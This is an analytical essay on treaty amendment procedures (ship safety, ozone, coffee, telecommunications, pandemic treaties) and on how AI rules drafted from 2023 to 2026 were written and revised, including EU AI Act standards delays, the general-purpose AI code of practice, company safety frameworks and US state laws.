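Suppose a convention has 150 parties, and 40 accept an amendment, 10 oppose it and 100 do nothing. Under the 1960 rule the amendment fails, because it needs 100 acceptances. Under the 1974 rule it passes, because blocking it would take 51 objections. Many governments fail to ratify technical changes because they are busy, and under the 1960 rule this had the same effect as opposing them.

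A government that objects to an amendment is not bound by it, but other governments need not recognise its ships' certificates on the matters the amendment covers. The parties also excluded the convention's articles and its general chapter on surveys and certificates from this procedure, so changes to those still need acceptance by two thirds of the parties. New rules on a ship's structure normally apply only to ships built afterwards. This spares owners from having to rebuild their fleets every few years, but it also means that ships built under a flawed rule can stay in service for decades.

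IMO's experience bears on the illustrative break-even rule for issuing a standard early. In its main example, the early text was worth issuing if a serious flaw cost less than 80 months without a rule. Assume that the flaw does as much harm each month as having no rule. The 1966 ship safety amendments became binding only when the 1974 convention came into force in May 1980, about 162 months after their adoption. A flaw that takes that long to correct makes the early text a mistake. If tacit acceptance corrects it in 24 months, the same early text is worthwhile. (This leaves out the time needed to discover the flaw, which no amendment procedure shortens.)

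Governments can also escape a slow amendment rule by replacing the whole treaty, as they did in 1974. Helfer describes a more forceful case from the 1990s in *Flexibility in International Agreements*. The United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old world trade agreement, which had special provisions for developing countries, and joined the new World Trade Organization treaties, which members had to accept as a package. Developing countries then had to do the same or lose their trade rights with the two largest markets.

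### Framework and protocol

In the early 1980s scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, were thinning the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Negotiators could not agree on how to control them. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most aerosol uses, while the European Community wanted to cap production capacity. Each side proposed roughly what it had already done at home.

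Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985. It set no limits on CFCs, but it committed them to research and exchange information, and set rules for adding protocols. In a resolution passed alongside it, they called for talks on a protocol to resume, with 1987 as the target. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

The negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, after nine months of formal talks. They still lacked proof that CFCs had caused the Antarctic loss, so they agreed to halve consumption by 1998 and to review the limits at least every four years in the light of scientific assessments. The protocol provides for two kinds of change:

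- An adjustment alters the limits on a chemical that the protocol already covers. The parties try for consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority, which originally had to represent at least half of their total consumption. It binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice.
- An amendment adds new chemicals or new institutions. It binds only the governments that ratify it.

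Governments had therefore accepted in advance that others might tighten their CFC limits, but they had not accepted this for chemicals that nobody had yet discussed. The table shows how the CFC limits changed for developed countries, with all cuts measured from 1986 levels.

| Decision | Limits on CFC consumption | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | Freeze from mid-1989, 20% cut from mid-1993, 50% cut from mid-1998 | January 1989 |
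| London, June 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 | March 1991 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, 100% from 1996 | September 1993 |

If a country used 100 units of CFCs in 1986, the original text would have allowed it 325 units from 1996 through 2000 (two and a half years at 80 units a year and two and a half at 50). The 1992 adjustment allowed none, apart from small exemptions. The 1987 limits were clearly too weak, but the parties corrected them before most had taken effect.

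The amendments took longer to come into force. The 1990 amendment, which added other chemicals and a fund to help developing countries, took 26 months, and the 1992 one took 19. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, which manufacturers had adopted as substitutes for CFCs and which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali amendment is a fairly clear example of rework, since it deals with a side effect of the solution the protocol encouraged. It has applied since 2019, but only among the governments that have ratified it, which the United States did in 2022.

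The protocol's procedure was only one reason for its success. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, decided in 1988 to stop making them. Substitutes became available sooner than many had expected. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which made staying out expensive.

The climate negotiators used a similar design with much weaker results. They agreed on a framework convention in 1992 and on their first protocol, in Kyoto, in 1997. In December 2012 they adopted an amendment setting new emission limits for 2013 to 2020, which 144 parties had to accept before it took effect. It came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. Reducing fossil fuel use affects far more of the economy than replacing CFCs, so a faster amendment rule might have led governments to agree to weaker limits or to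 leave the treaty.

### How common flexible treaties are

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has measured how often governments design treaties to be changed. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) describes her random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, which date from 1925 to 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of researchers recorded the terms of each agreement, and another judged the problem it was meant to solve, so that neither judgement would influence the other.

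Most of these 234 agreements have a limited duration. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book, reports a time limit in just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) found that 19 per cent of the agreements have an escape clause, which lets a party suspend some duties for a time, and 70 per cent let a party withdraw. Only 13 have no time limit, escape clause or withdrawal clause.

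Koremenos explains limited duration mainly by uncertainty about how an agreement's costs and benefits will change. Her coders found a high degree of this uncertainty in 60 per cent of the sample. In an earlier sample of 145 agreements, reported in *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009), it affected 80 per cent of economic agreements, 68 per cent of security agreements, 48 per cent of environmental agreements and 43 per cent of human rights agreements. Her statistical tests, first published in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), support the prediction that governments limit a treaty's duration more often when uncertainty is high.

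She illustrates this benefit with the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. The two sides probably could not have agreed on a permanent division, but they could accept one that would soon expire. They renegotiated the quotas three times, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 per cent in the 1983 one.

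Expiry dates may also speed up the negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that, in a random sample, agreements with no expiry date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. The proposed explanation is that governments have more reason to hold out for better terms when those terms will last longer, which resembles the war of attrition in standards committees. Suppose a government could gain an extra 2 units a year by holding out for better terms, but would lose 12 units in total by doing so. Holding out would be worthwhile for a 50-year agreement, where the better terms bring an extra 100 units, but not for a 5-year one, where they bring only 10. But governments may also choose short agreements for matters that are easy to settle, in which case the expiry date explains less of the difference.

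The sample provides little evidence about large treaties on new technologies. Most of the agreements are between two countries, which can replace a text much more easily than 150 can. All of them entered into force, so the data cannot show how often negotiations failed despite a flexible design.

An expiry date puts more pressure on governments than a review clause like those in several AI laws. If a review ends in deadlock, the old text stays in force. An expiring treaty lapses unless its members act, so members who value it have a reason to compromise, but those who dislike it can let it lapse. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came close to this arrangement. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent, but states without nuclear weapons resisted, and the two sides compromised on a term of 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

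Flexibility creates a risk that Helfer describes as opportunism. If governments can leave or suspend a treaty whenever it becomes inconvenient, their partners have less reason to invest in complying. But of 5,416 multilateral treaties registered between 1945 and 2004, only 191 had lost even one member through withdrawal. Some of those withdrawals were cooperative, because governments were leaving an old treaty to join its replacement.

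### The 2012 telecommunication regulations

A revision conference can also divide states that the existing text had united. The ITU's International Telecommunication Regulations set general principles for international telephone traffic and payments. Governments had last revised them in 1988, when most telephone companies were state monopolies and few people used the internet. In December 2012, governments met in Dubai for two weeks to update the regulations.

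Russia, China and many Arab and African governments wanted the regulations to recognise a larger role for states in communications, including the internet. The United States and most European governments wanted the internet left out. The ITU's secretary-general had promised to proceed by consensus, but the conference ended with votes on the disputed passages. The final text contained articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, and a non-binding resolution on the internet. Supporters said these were harmless, while opponents feared that governments would use them to justify censorship.

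Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did. The new regulations came into force in 2015 for the states that accepted them, and the 1988 text still applies to the others. Two expert groups, set up in 2017 and 2019, could not agree on whether to revise the regulations again.

The same organisation had revised its radio rules in February 2012 without a comparable split. All states lose if their transmitters interfere with each other, so they need a common text. But telephone companies could by then exchange traffic under private contracts, so governments that disliked the Dubai text lost little by refusing it. The 24-year gap since the last revision probably made agreement harder, because delegates had to deal with a generation of political and commercial change in a fortnight.

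### The Pandemic Agreement

Governments began negotiating a pandemic treaty after Covid-19 and missed their first deadline, in May 2024. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025. Governments left the hardest part, the exchange of pathogen samples and genetic data for a share of the resulting products, to an annex to be written later.

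The main text settles that, in a pandemic, participating manufacturers are to offer WHO about 20 per cent of their production as it is made, at least half of it as a donation. The text leaves open who counts as a participant, what their contracts will say and what they must pay or provide between pandemics. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine companies, left the talks in January 2025.

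The annex missed its first deadline, in May 2026. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports that in September delegates were still discussing how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases should take part. A few delegations told the network that the stakes were too high to rush. The same month, one of the agreement's architects argued the opposite in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

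Two more weeks of talks ended on 13 November. Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The annex was still unfinished, and the new target for finishing it is the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

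The agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, so none of it is binding yet, including the parts that governments settled in 2025. Once open for signature, it will need 60 ratifications to take effect. Making signature depend on the annex gives developing countries leverage, since rich countries cannot take the rest of the agreement and abandon the annex. It also means that deferring the annex has not so far brought any legal duties into force sooner.

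### When deferral helps

Deferral worked best where governments lacked knowledge and shared an interest in using it once they had it. Aviation engineers could find out how aircraft should approach a runway, and every airline benefited from the answer. Dividing profitable air routes, by contrast, involved a conflict of interest that research could not have removed. Most disputes involve both problems. In 1985, ozone negotiators lacked scientific evidence and were also protecting their own countries' chemical companies. Cheaper substitutes reduced the conflict of interest while scientists worked on the evidence.

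Waiting can also make a dispute harder to settle. In Ginzburg's model of voting, parties agree more easily before they know who will benefit. The coffee exporters recreated some of that uncertainty by limiting how long each division of quotas would last. If negotiators put off a question about money until the winners are obvious, the losers may no longer have a reason to agree.

A useful early text also needs some duties that apply before it is revised. The Montreal Protocol froze CFC consumption while the parties negotiated deeper cuts. The Vienna Convention set no limits, but it kept scientists and officials meeting, and the accompanying resolution gave them a target date. The Pandemic Agreement's deadlines have had less effect, perhaps because governments can extend them without losing any existing protection.

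Governments will not always accept a procedure that makes revision easy, because a state that expects to be outvoted may refuse to join a treaty whose other members can bind it later. Negotiators may therefore move the dispute from the rule itself to the procedure for changing it. The successful designs limited what a majority could do. States that object to a ship safety amendment are not bound by it, states can declare differences from aviation standards, and parties to the ozone treaty could tighten limits only on chemicals already listed. For a new technology, drafters would have to decide at the start which details experts may update and which changes need new consent from governments, though they may not yet know which details will matter.

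## AI rules and standards drafted from 2023 to 2026

Most rules written specifically for advanced AI date from 2023 or later, so few have applied long enough to show whether they prevent harm, but their drafting is easier to study. Within three years, the European Union had a formal committee draft standards and independent experts write a code more quickly, while American states required AI companies to write, publish and follow their own safety rules.

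| Instrument | Drafting | What it settles | What it leaves to later | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standards | Requested May 2023, one published by October 2026 | How providers of high-risk systems can show compliance | Every subject except quality management | Start of the legal duties postponed |
| EU code of practice | September 2024 to July 2025 | Steps for assessing and reporting risks from the most capable models | How much risk is acceptable | Some duties narrowed between drafts |
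| Company frameworks | First published September 2023 | Each company's own danger levels and safeguards | Safeguards for more capable models | Repeated revisions, some stricter and some looser |
| California law | January to September 2025 | Published frameworks, incident reports | What a framework must achieve | Yearly review of definitions from 2027 |
| New York law | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Similar duties, with quicker incident reports | What a framework must achieve | Amended before taking effect |
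| Illinois law | Signed July 2026 | Similar duties, plus independent audits | The audits, which start in 2028 | Not yet in force |
| Safety institutes' principles | Agreed November 2024 | Qualities of a good risk assessment | Specific tests and limits | Joint trials of testing methods |

### Late standards for the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's online overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assists in surgery. The duties are general. For instance, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must make it appropriately accurate, but the act doesn't specify an error rate.

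Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has approved and cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its method is good enough. If the standards are missing, providers of some biometric systems must use an outside assessor instead of assessing their own products.

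CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up a joint AI committee called JTC 21 in June 2021. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, and set a deadline of April 2025. The drawback of starting early was that the committee was working from a proposal that lawmakers were still changing.

In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays", according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The decision replaced the first request with one that matched the final law. It listed ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025.

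The Commission signed the decision ten weeks before that deadline. CEN and CENELEC had already told Euronews (2025) in April that the work would extend into 2026. Nobody involved can have expected the committee to finish in August, so the second missed deadline is weak evidence about how fast it was working.

CEN and CENELEC published their first standard under the request, on quality management, in October 2026. It covers how a provider organises its work, and iTeh's *M/613*, a catalogue of the requested texts, lists its draft at 56 pages. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the other standards as still under development. The published standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed and cited it.

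The first standard arrived 41 months after the request and 18 months after the original deadline. Forty-one months is fairly ordinary for ISO, IEC or the IETF, but the Commission's first deadline allowed only 23 months for ten new and contested subjects. Much of the delay therefore comes from an optimistic timetable, although it is still growing for the unfinished standards.

### Why the committee fell behind

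The committee's secretariat gave its own explanation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials. It said that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, that agreement among many interests took time, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard. Broad participation meant training newcomers, and the timetable apparently did not allow for this.

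Some of the science was missing too. An article in The European Files notes that subjects such as trustworthiness still lack maturity or scientific consensus. A committee can settle a dispute between two working designs by choosing one, but it has no reliable test to choose when researchers do not yet know how to measure a property.

These explanations come from people with an interest in defending the committee, but the European Commission also found technical problems. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before the first deadline. In its reply to a later inquiry, the Commission said the main problems were the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The drafts therefore needed more work before they were ready for final votes.

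Using ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems that ISO and IEC published in December 2023, might have saved time. But the Commission decided that it could not serve the AI Act's rules on quality management, because its purpose and its definition of "risk" were fundamentally different from the act's. ISO's management standards mainly address risks to an organisation's objectives, while the act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. Quick treaty negotiations nearly always started from an existing text, but such a text saves time only if its purpose is close enough to that of the new one.

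### Speeding up the drafting

The secretariat had already shortened administrative steps when, in October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted stronger measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two main changes:

- A small group of experts who were already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them for information and final comments.
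- If the public enquiry on a draft had a positive result, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote that normally follows. The committee would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would begin preparing immediately after publication.

The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. *Standard Setting*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the vote as the fourth of six steps, so most of the ordinary procedure remained, including the enquiry among national organisations.

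Deferring comments to the next version is planned rework. Some comments will ask for additions, which can reasonably wait. Others may point out mistakes, and a company that follows the first version could then get the presumption of conformity even though a reviewer had already reported a fault in the standard. The Commission can prevent this by refusing to cite the standard, but that would also lose most of the time saved.

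Within days, several project leaders asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the normal process. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they objected to giving the most delayed standards to handpicked experts. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a commentary by the law firm CMS, reports that critics in the committee expected the change to weaken consensus and seriously harm standardisation. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that anyone could still comment during the enquiry.

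The critics' objection to the order of events was reasonable, because comments on a nearly finished draft seldom change its structure, whereas members of a working group can influence the text while it is still open. In the bargaining models, a neutral participant can end a deadlock by choosing between rival proposals. But the drafting group's members were already involved in the work and may have had a stake in the disputed passages.

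CMS advised companies to expect late changes and early revisions, and to focus on measures they would need under any version, such as data governance and bias testing. The advice is sensible, but it shows that a hurried standard gives companies less certainty than its publication date suggests.

Only one standard had been published by late October 2026, so the measures had not yet delivered what the boards wanted. That standard is weak evidence about the drafting group, because CMS lists trustworthiness, datasets and bias as the subjects on the faster track. Its progress still gives a rough idea of how long the remaining standards could take. CEN and CENELEC were about to open its enquiry when they announced the new measures, and they published it about a year later. At that pace, a draft that enters its enquiry after November 2026 would be published too late for the postponed start of the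 duties it supports.

### Postponing the high-risk duties

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In April 2025 a Commission spokesperson told Kroet (2025) that the Commission might offer "alternative solutions" if the standards were late. The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own common specifications instead, but the Commission said in its reply to the inquiry that it had no plans to do so at that stage and might issue guidance.

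On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties themselves. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains that the proposal linked their start to the availability of standards and other support, and would delay them by at most 16 months. Parliament and the Council replaced this link with fixed dates. The duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later.

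Lawmakers finished just in time. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council gave its approval on 29 June. The regulation, numbered 2026/1744, is dated 8 July. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the old start date. (The European Parliamentary Research Service gives 29 May as the adoption date, which does not match the official text.)

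The regulation's preamble gives the late standards as one reason for the change. It also cites delays in setting up national authorities and systems for assessing products, and concludes that together these had made compliance more burdensome than expected. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a parliamentary briefing from March, describes the same two problems. Finished standards might therefore not have been enough to keep the original date.

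The postponement was arguably prudent. No harmonised standard was available in August 2026, so each company would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight meant, and each national authority might have judged the guess differently. Large companies could have paid lawyers and consultants to help show that they complied, but this would have been harder for small companies, which rely more on ready-made standards. Some small companies might have bought expensive systems that did not meet the eventual standard.

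Critics saw the proposed postponement of the EU's high-risk AI rules as a reward for delay. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025) reported for Reuters, in *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027*, that the proposal followed pushback from large technology companies. The civil rights group ECNL, in *AI Omnibus*, calls the delay the most consequential change and complains that the Commission made no proper impact assessment. In *AI Omnibus deal*, EDRi, another civil rights group, urged Parliament to reject what it considered a rushed weakening of "hard-won safeguards". The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), asked lawmakers to reconsider the delay and worried about businesses that had already invested in compliance.

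These accounts contain no evidence that companies deliberately slowed the committee, but an incentive to delay can affect behaviour even when nobody plans to act on it. A company may gain from each month of argument if it expects strict duties to begin only when a standard is ready. That gain weakens the pressure to settle that the bargaining models rely on.

The Commission's original proposal would have strengthened this incentive, up to the 16-month limit. Fixed dates are better in this respect, because a slow committee no longer postpones anything. But several standards may still be missing in December 2027. Lawmakers would then face the same choice, and companies that remember 2026 may not believe the new date is final.

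Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the postponement from the opposite side. She argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments gave the EU more time without fixing this. If she is right, better standards would make the duties clearer but no more reasonable, and the extra 16 months would do little good.

The amending law changed more than dates. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, for example, objects that companies will have to enter less information in a public database. The law also gives the standards bodies more work. The EUR-Lex text says the Commission should request further standards "without undue delay" for companies covered by both the AI Act and older product laws. These are supposed to build on the AI Act standards, most of which do not exist yet.

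### Transparency in the committee

Outsiders have had difficulty judging the delay because so much of the committee's work is confidential. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' interests and the minutes of meetings.

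The Commission answered that drafts have no legal effect until it cites the finished standard, and that disclosing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also cited a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. These claims are hard to compare with the complaint because the Commission, by its own account, could see only which national organisation had appointed each expert, and because an "independent" consultant may have clients in the industry.

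In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called these issues significant because finished standards form part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing harmonised standards, but it did not rule on access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

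Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the summary of her decision in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and thought the Commission's review of finished standards was meaningful, but suggested ways the Commission could encourage more openness. Two days later she publicised her request for more openness in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

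More openness might slow the committee a little if members became more guarded, but it would also make the dispute about delay easier to settle. Simcoe could measure the effect of commercial interests at the IETF because its drafts and emails are public. For JTC 21, even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which trade unions publish to help outsiders follow the work, has to refer readers to their national standards organisation for details of any project.

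### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These rules applied from 2 August 2025. Lawmakers provided for a code of practice to explain the rules in time, rather than relying on a standards committee. Companies can sign the code voluntarily and use it to show how they comply.

The European Commission's AI Office opened the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI on 30 September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, and the final code on 10 July 2025. This was ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May, but three weeks before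 companies' duties under the act began.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI took just over nine months to draft because the chairs controlled the text. They considered comments after each draft but did not need consensus or a vote. Their task was also easier in some ways than that of JTC 21, which was writing for thousands of companies in fields from education to surgery. The code's safety chapter applies only to companies with the most capable models, perhaps a dozen, and several of them had already published safety frameworks that the chairs could borrow from.

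The code's contents changed a good deal between drafts. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the serious risks that companies had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they could choose to consider, and members of the European Parliament protested. The final code requires companies to look for other risks in addition to the four it specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chairs also cut the number of safety commitments from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final text, partly by merging them.

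The chairs may have made these changes to remove weak or duplicated requirements in response to good comments, or they may have made concessions so that large companies would sign. A voluntary code needs signatures to have any effect, so its drafters had to consider what companies would accept, even though the companies had no formal veto. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model developers had received privileged access through workshops of their own.

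More than two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Companies that do not sign must still obey the act and explain to the AI Office how they do so.

The code mostly sets procedures. A signatory must write a safety framework, assess each of its most capable models before release, send the AI Office a report and notify it of serious incidents. The deadline for the first notification ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. But each company sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could find the same danger and both follow the code even if only one releases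 its model.

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026. It presented the code as a comparable practical tool, though only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. Nobody has begun to draft a standard for these models, and the code has become a substitute for one. ETUC's newsletter reports that in 2025 the Commission was consulting on a second code, about transparency for AI systems.

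There is little evidence about how the code has been used. Signatories send their full reports to the AI Office but do not have to publish them. The Commission had promised to be lenient with signatories during the first year, and it could not fine companies for breaking the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. The code was ready when companies needed it and most leading developers signed it, but the evidence so far does not show that it has made their models safer.

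### Company safety frameworks

The code drew on frameworks that began as voluntary company documents. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under each framework, if tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further.

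At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and most did. This was among the quickest cases of coordination in AI safety, and the promise required little of each company, since each would decide what its own framework contained.

The first frameworks were openly incomplete. Anthropic's 2023 policy defined safety levels by analogy with those for biological laboratories but left the fourth level undefined. The company committed to defining it before any of its models reached the third. This approach resembles a framework convention that leaves details to later protocols, except that a company can write the next part or change its commitment without anyone else's consent.

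Companies have often used that freedom. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, saying it would handle the problem through other policies. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. The two companies had similar evidence but made opposite changes. At most one of these changes can have corrected a mistake about which dangers belong in such a framework, so it would make no sense to count every revision as a correction.

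Other revisions concern competition. The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy allows the company to relax its requirements, subject to conditions, if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The third version of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, dropped the company's general commitment to stop training or releasing more capable models whenever its safeguards fell short. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk and a roadmap for safety work.

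Anthropic argued that the science of testing was less clear than the company had hoped, and that one company's pause might achieve little if others carried on. Critics replied that a promise is most useful when keeping it becomes inconvenient. Both arguments reflect a company's weak private incentive to keep a burdensome safeguard that its rivals have dropped, and writing the rule early did not change that incentive.

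The EU's experts and American legislators still learned from the frequent changes. By the time they started work, they could see which elements the main frameworks shared and which had been hard to keep.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature passed an AI safety bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked experts for advice. A second, less strict bill, SB 53, was introduced in January 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. Its drafters could use the vetoed bill, the experts' report and AI companies' own frameworks.

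The law took effect in January 2026. Large developers of frontier AI must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. State officials must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027.

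SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but does not specify what it must promise. A company that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million, but it may stay within the law if it first weakens the framework and publishes its reasons. The law could discourage ambitious commitments, since a vague framework is harder to violate. It could also make companies less likely to weaken their commitments without saying so.

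New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act replaces that ban with publication duties, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The changes caused little disruption because the law had not yet applied to anyone, but their purpose was partly political.

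Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, which leaves time to work out what auditors should check. That gap matters because it is much easier to confirm that a company followed its framework than to confirm that the framework was adequate.

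The three laws are similar enough that one published framework may satisfy much of each, but their reporting rules differ more. A developer might have to report a serious incident within 72 hours in New York, within 15 days in California, and by a range of deadlines under the European code. The definitions of an incident also differ. Early action by several governments has produced some coordination and some duplication. A national or international rule could remove the duplication, but its drafters would now have to account for the systems that companies and officials have already built.

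### The safety institutes' principles

Several governments set up AI safety institutes in 2023 and 2024 to test advanced models. In November 2024 institutes and offices from nine countries and the EU met in San Francisco as an international network. They agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many kinds of participants, repeated over time, and reproducible.

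Few people would object to any of these, which helps explain why the members could agree at their first meeting. Their statement doesn't list tests that every institute should run, set a level of risk at which a developer should stop, or require anyone to act on the results. The institutes mostly advise governments and have little power to impose such requirements.

They began working on the technical gap through joint tests. At the first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes presented a trial that compared their methods for testing Meta's Llama 3.1 model on general knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

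Shared principles are not enough, because institutes can follow the same principles and still get different results. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 20 per cent of attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will record a 20 per cent success rate. An institute in another country that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will record 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Both tests could be transparent and reproducible, yet a rule restricting models that score above 50 per cent would apply to this model only in the second country.

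Disagreement about purpose has also slowed the network. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025 to emphasise security, and the United States renamed its own that June to emphasise standards and innovation. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name and described its subject as the measurement, evaluation and science of advanced AI. A narrower focus on measurement may make technical agreement easier, but it leaves governments to decide how much risk is acceptable.

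### Outcomes are still missing

The AI Act's main high-risk duties and the New York and Illinois laws had not begun to apply by December 2026. California's law had applied for 11 months. Nobody can measure what these rules have prevented, because the serious AI accidents they address are rare and one year is too short to detect a change. A rise in incident reports would not show whether the rules work, since a new duty to report will produce more reports even if incidents fall.

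The contrast between the code and the harmonised standards is also weaker evidence for quick drafting than the difference in time suggests. Drafting took nine months for the code and more than 41 for the standards, but the code has fewer users, borrowed more of its content and leaves each company to set the hardest limits. JTC 21 would probably also have finished sooner if it could have let every provider choose its own acceptable error rate. A fair comparison would need two texts that settled the same questions.

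Counting corrections would be just as misleading at this stage. Users have had no time to find faults in a standard published in October 2026, and CEN and CENELEC have said in advance that comments on hurried drafts may go into a second version.

The six drafts that CEN and CENELEC gave to a small group may eventually provide a better test, since researchers could compare them with the standards that followed the normal route. But the boards chose those six because they were the most delayed, so any extra corrections could come from harder subjects as well as from the shortened procedure. Researchers could begin to separate these causes if CEN and CENELEC published the comments they postponed and identified which ones reported errors.

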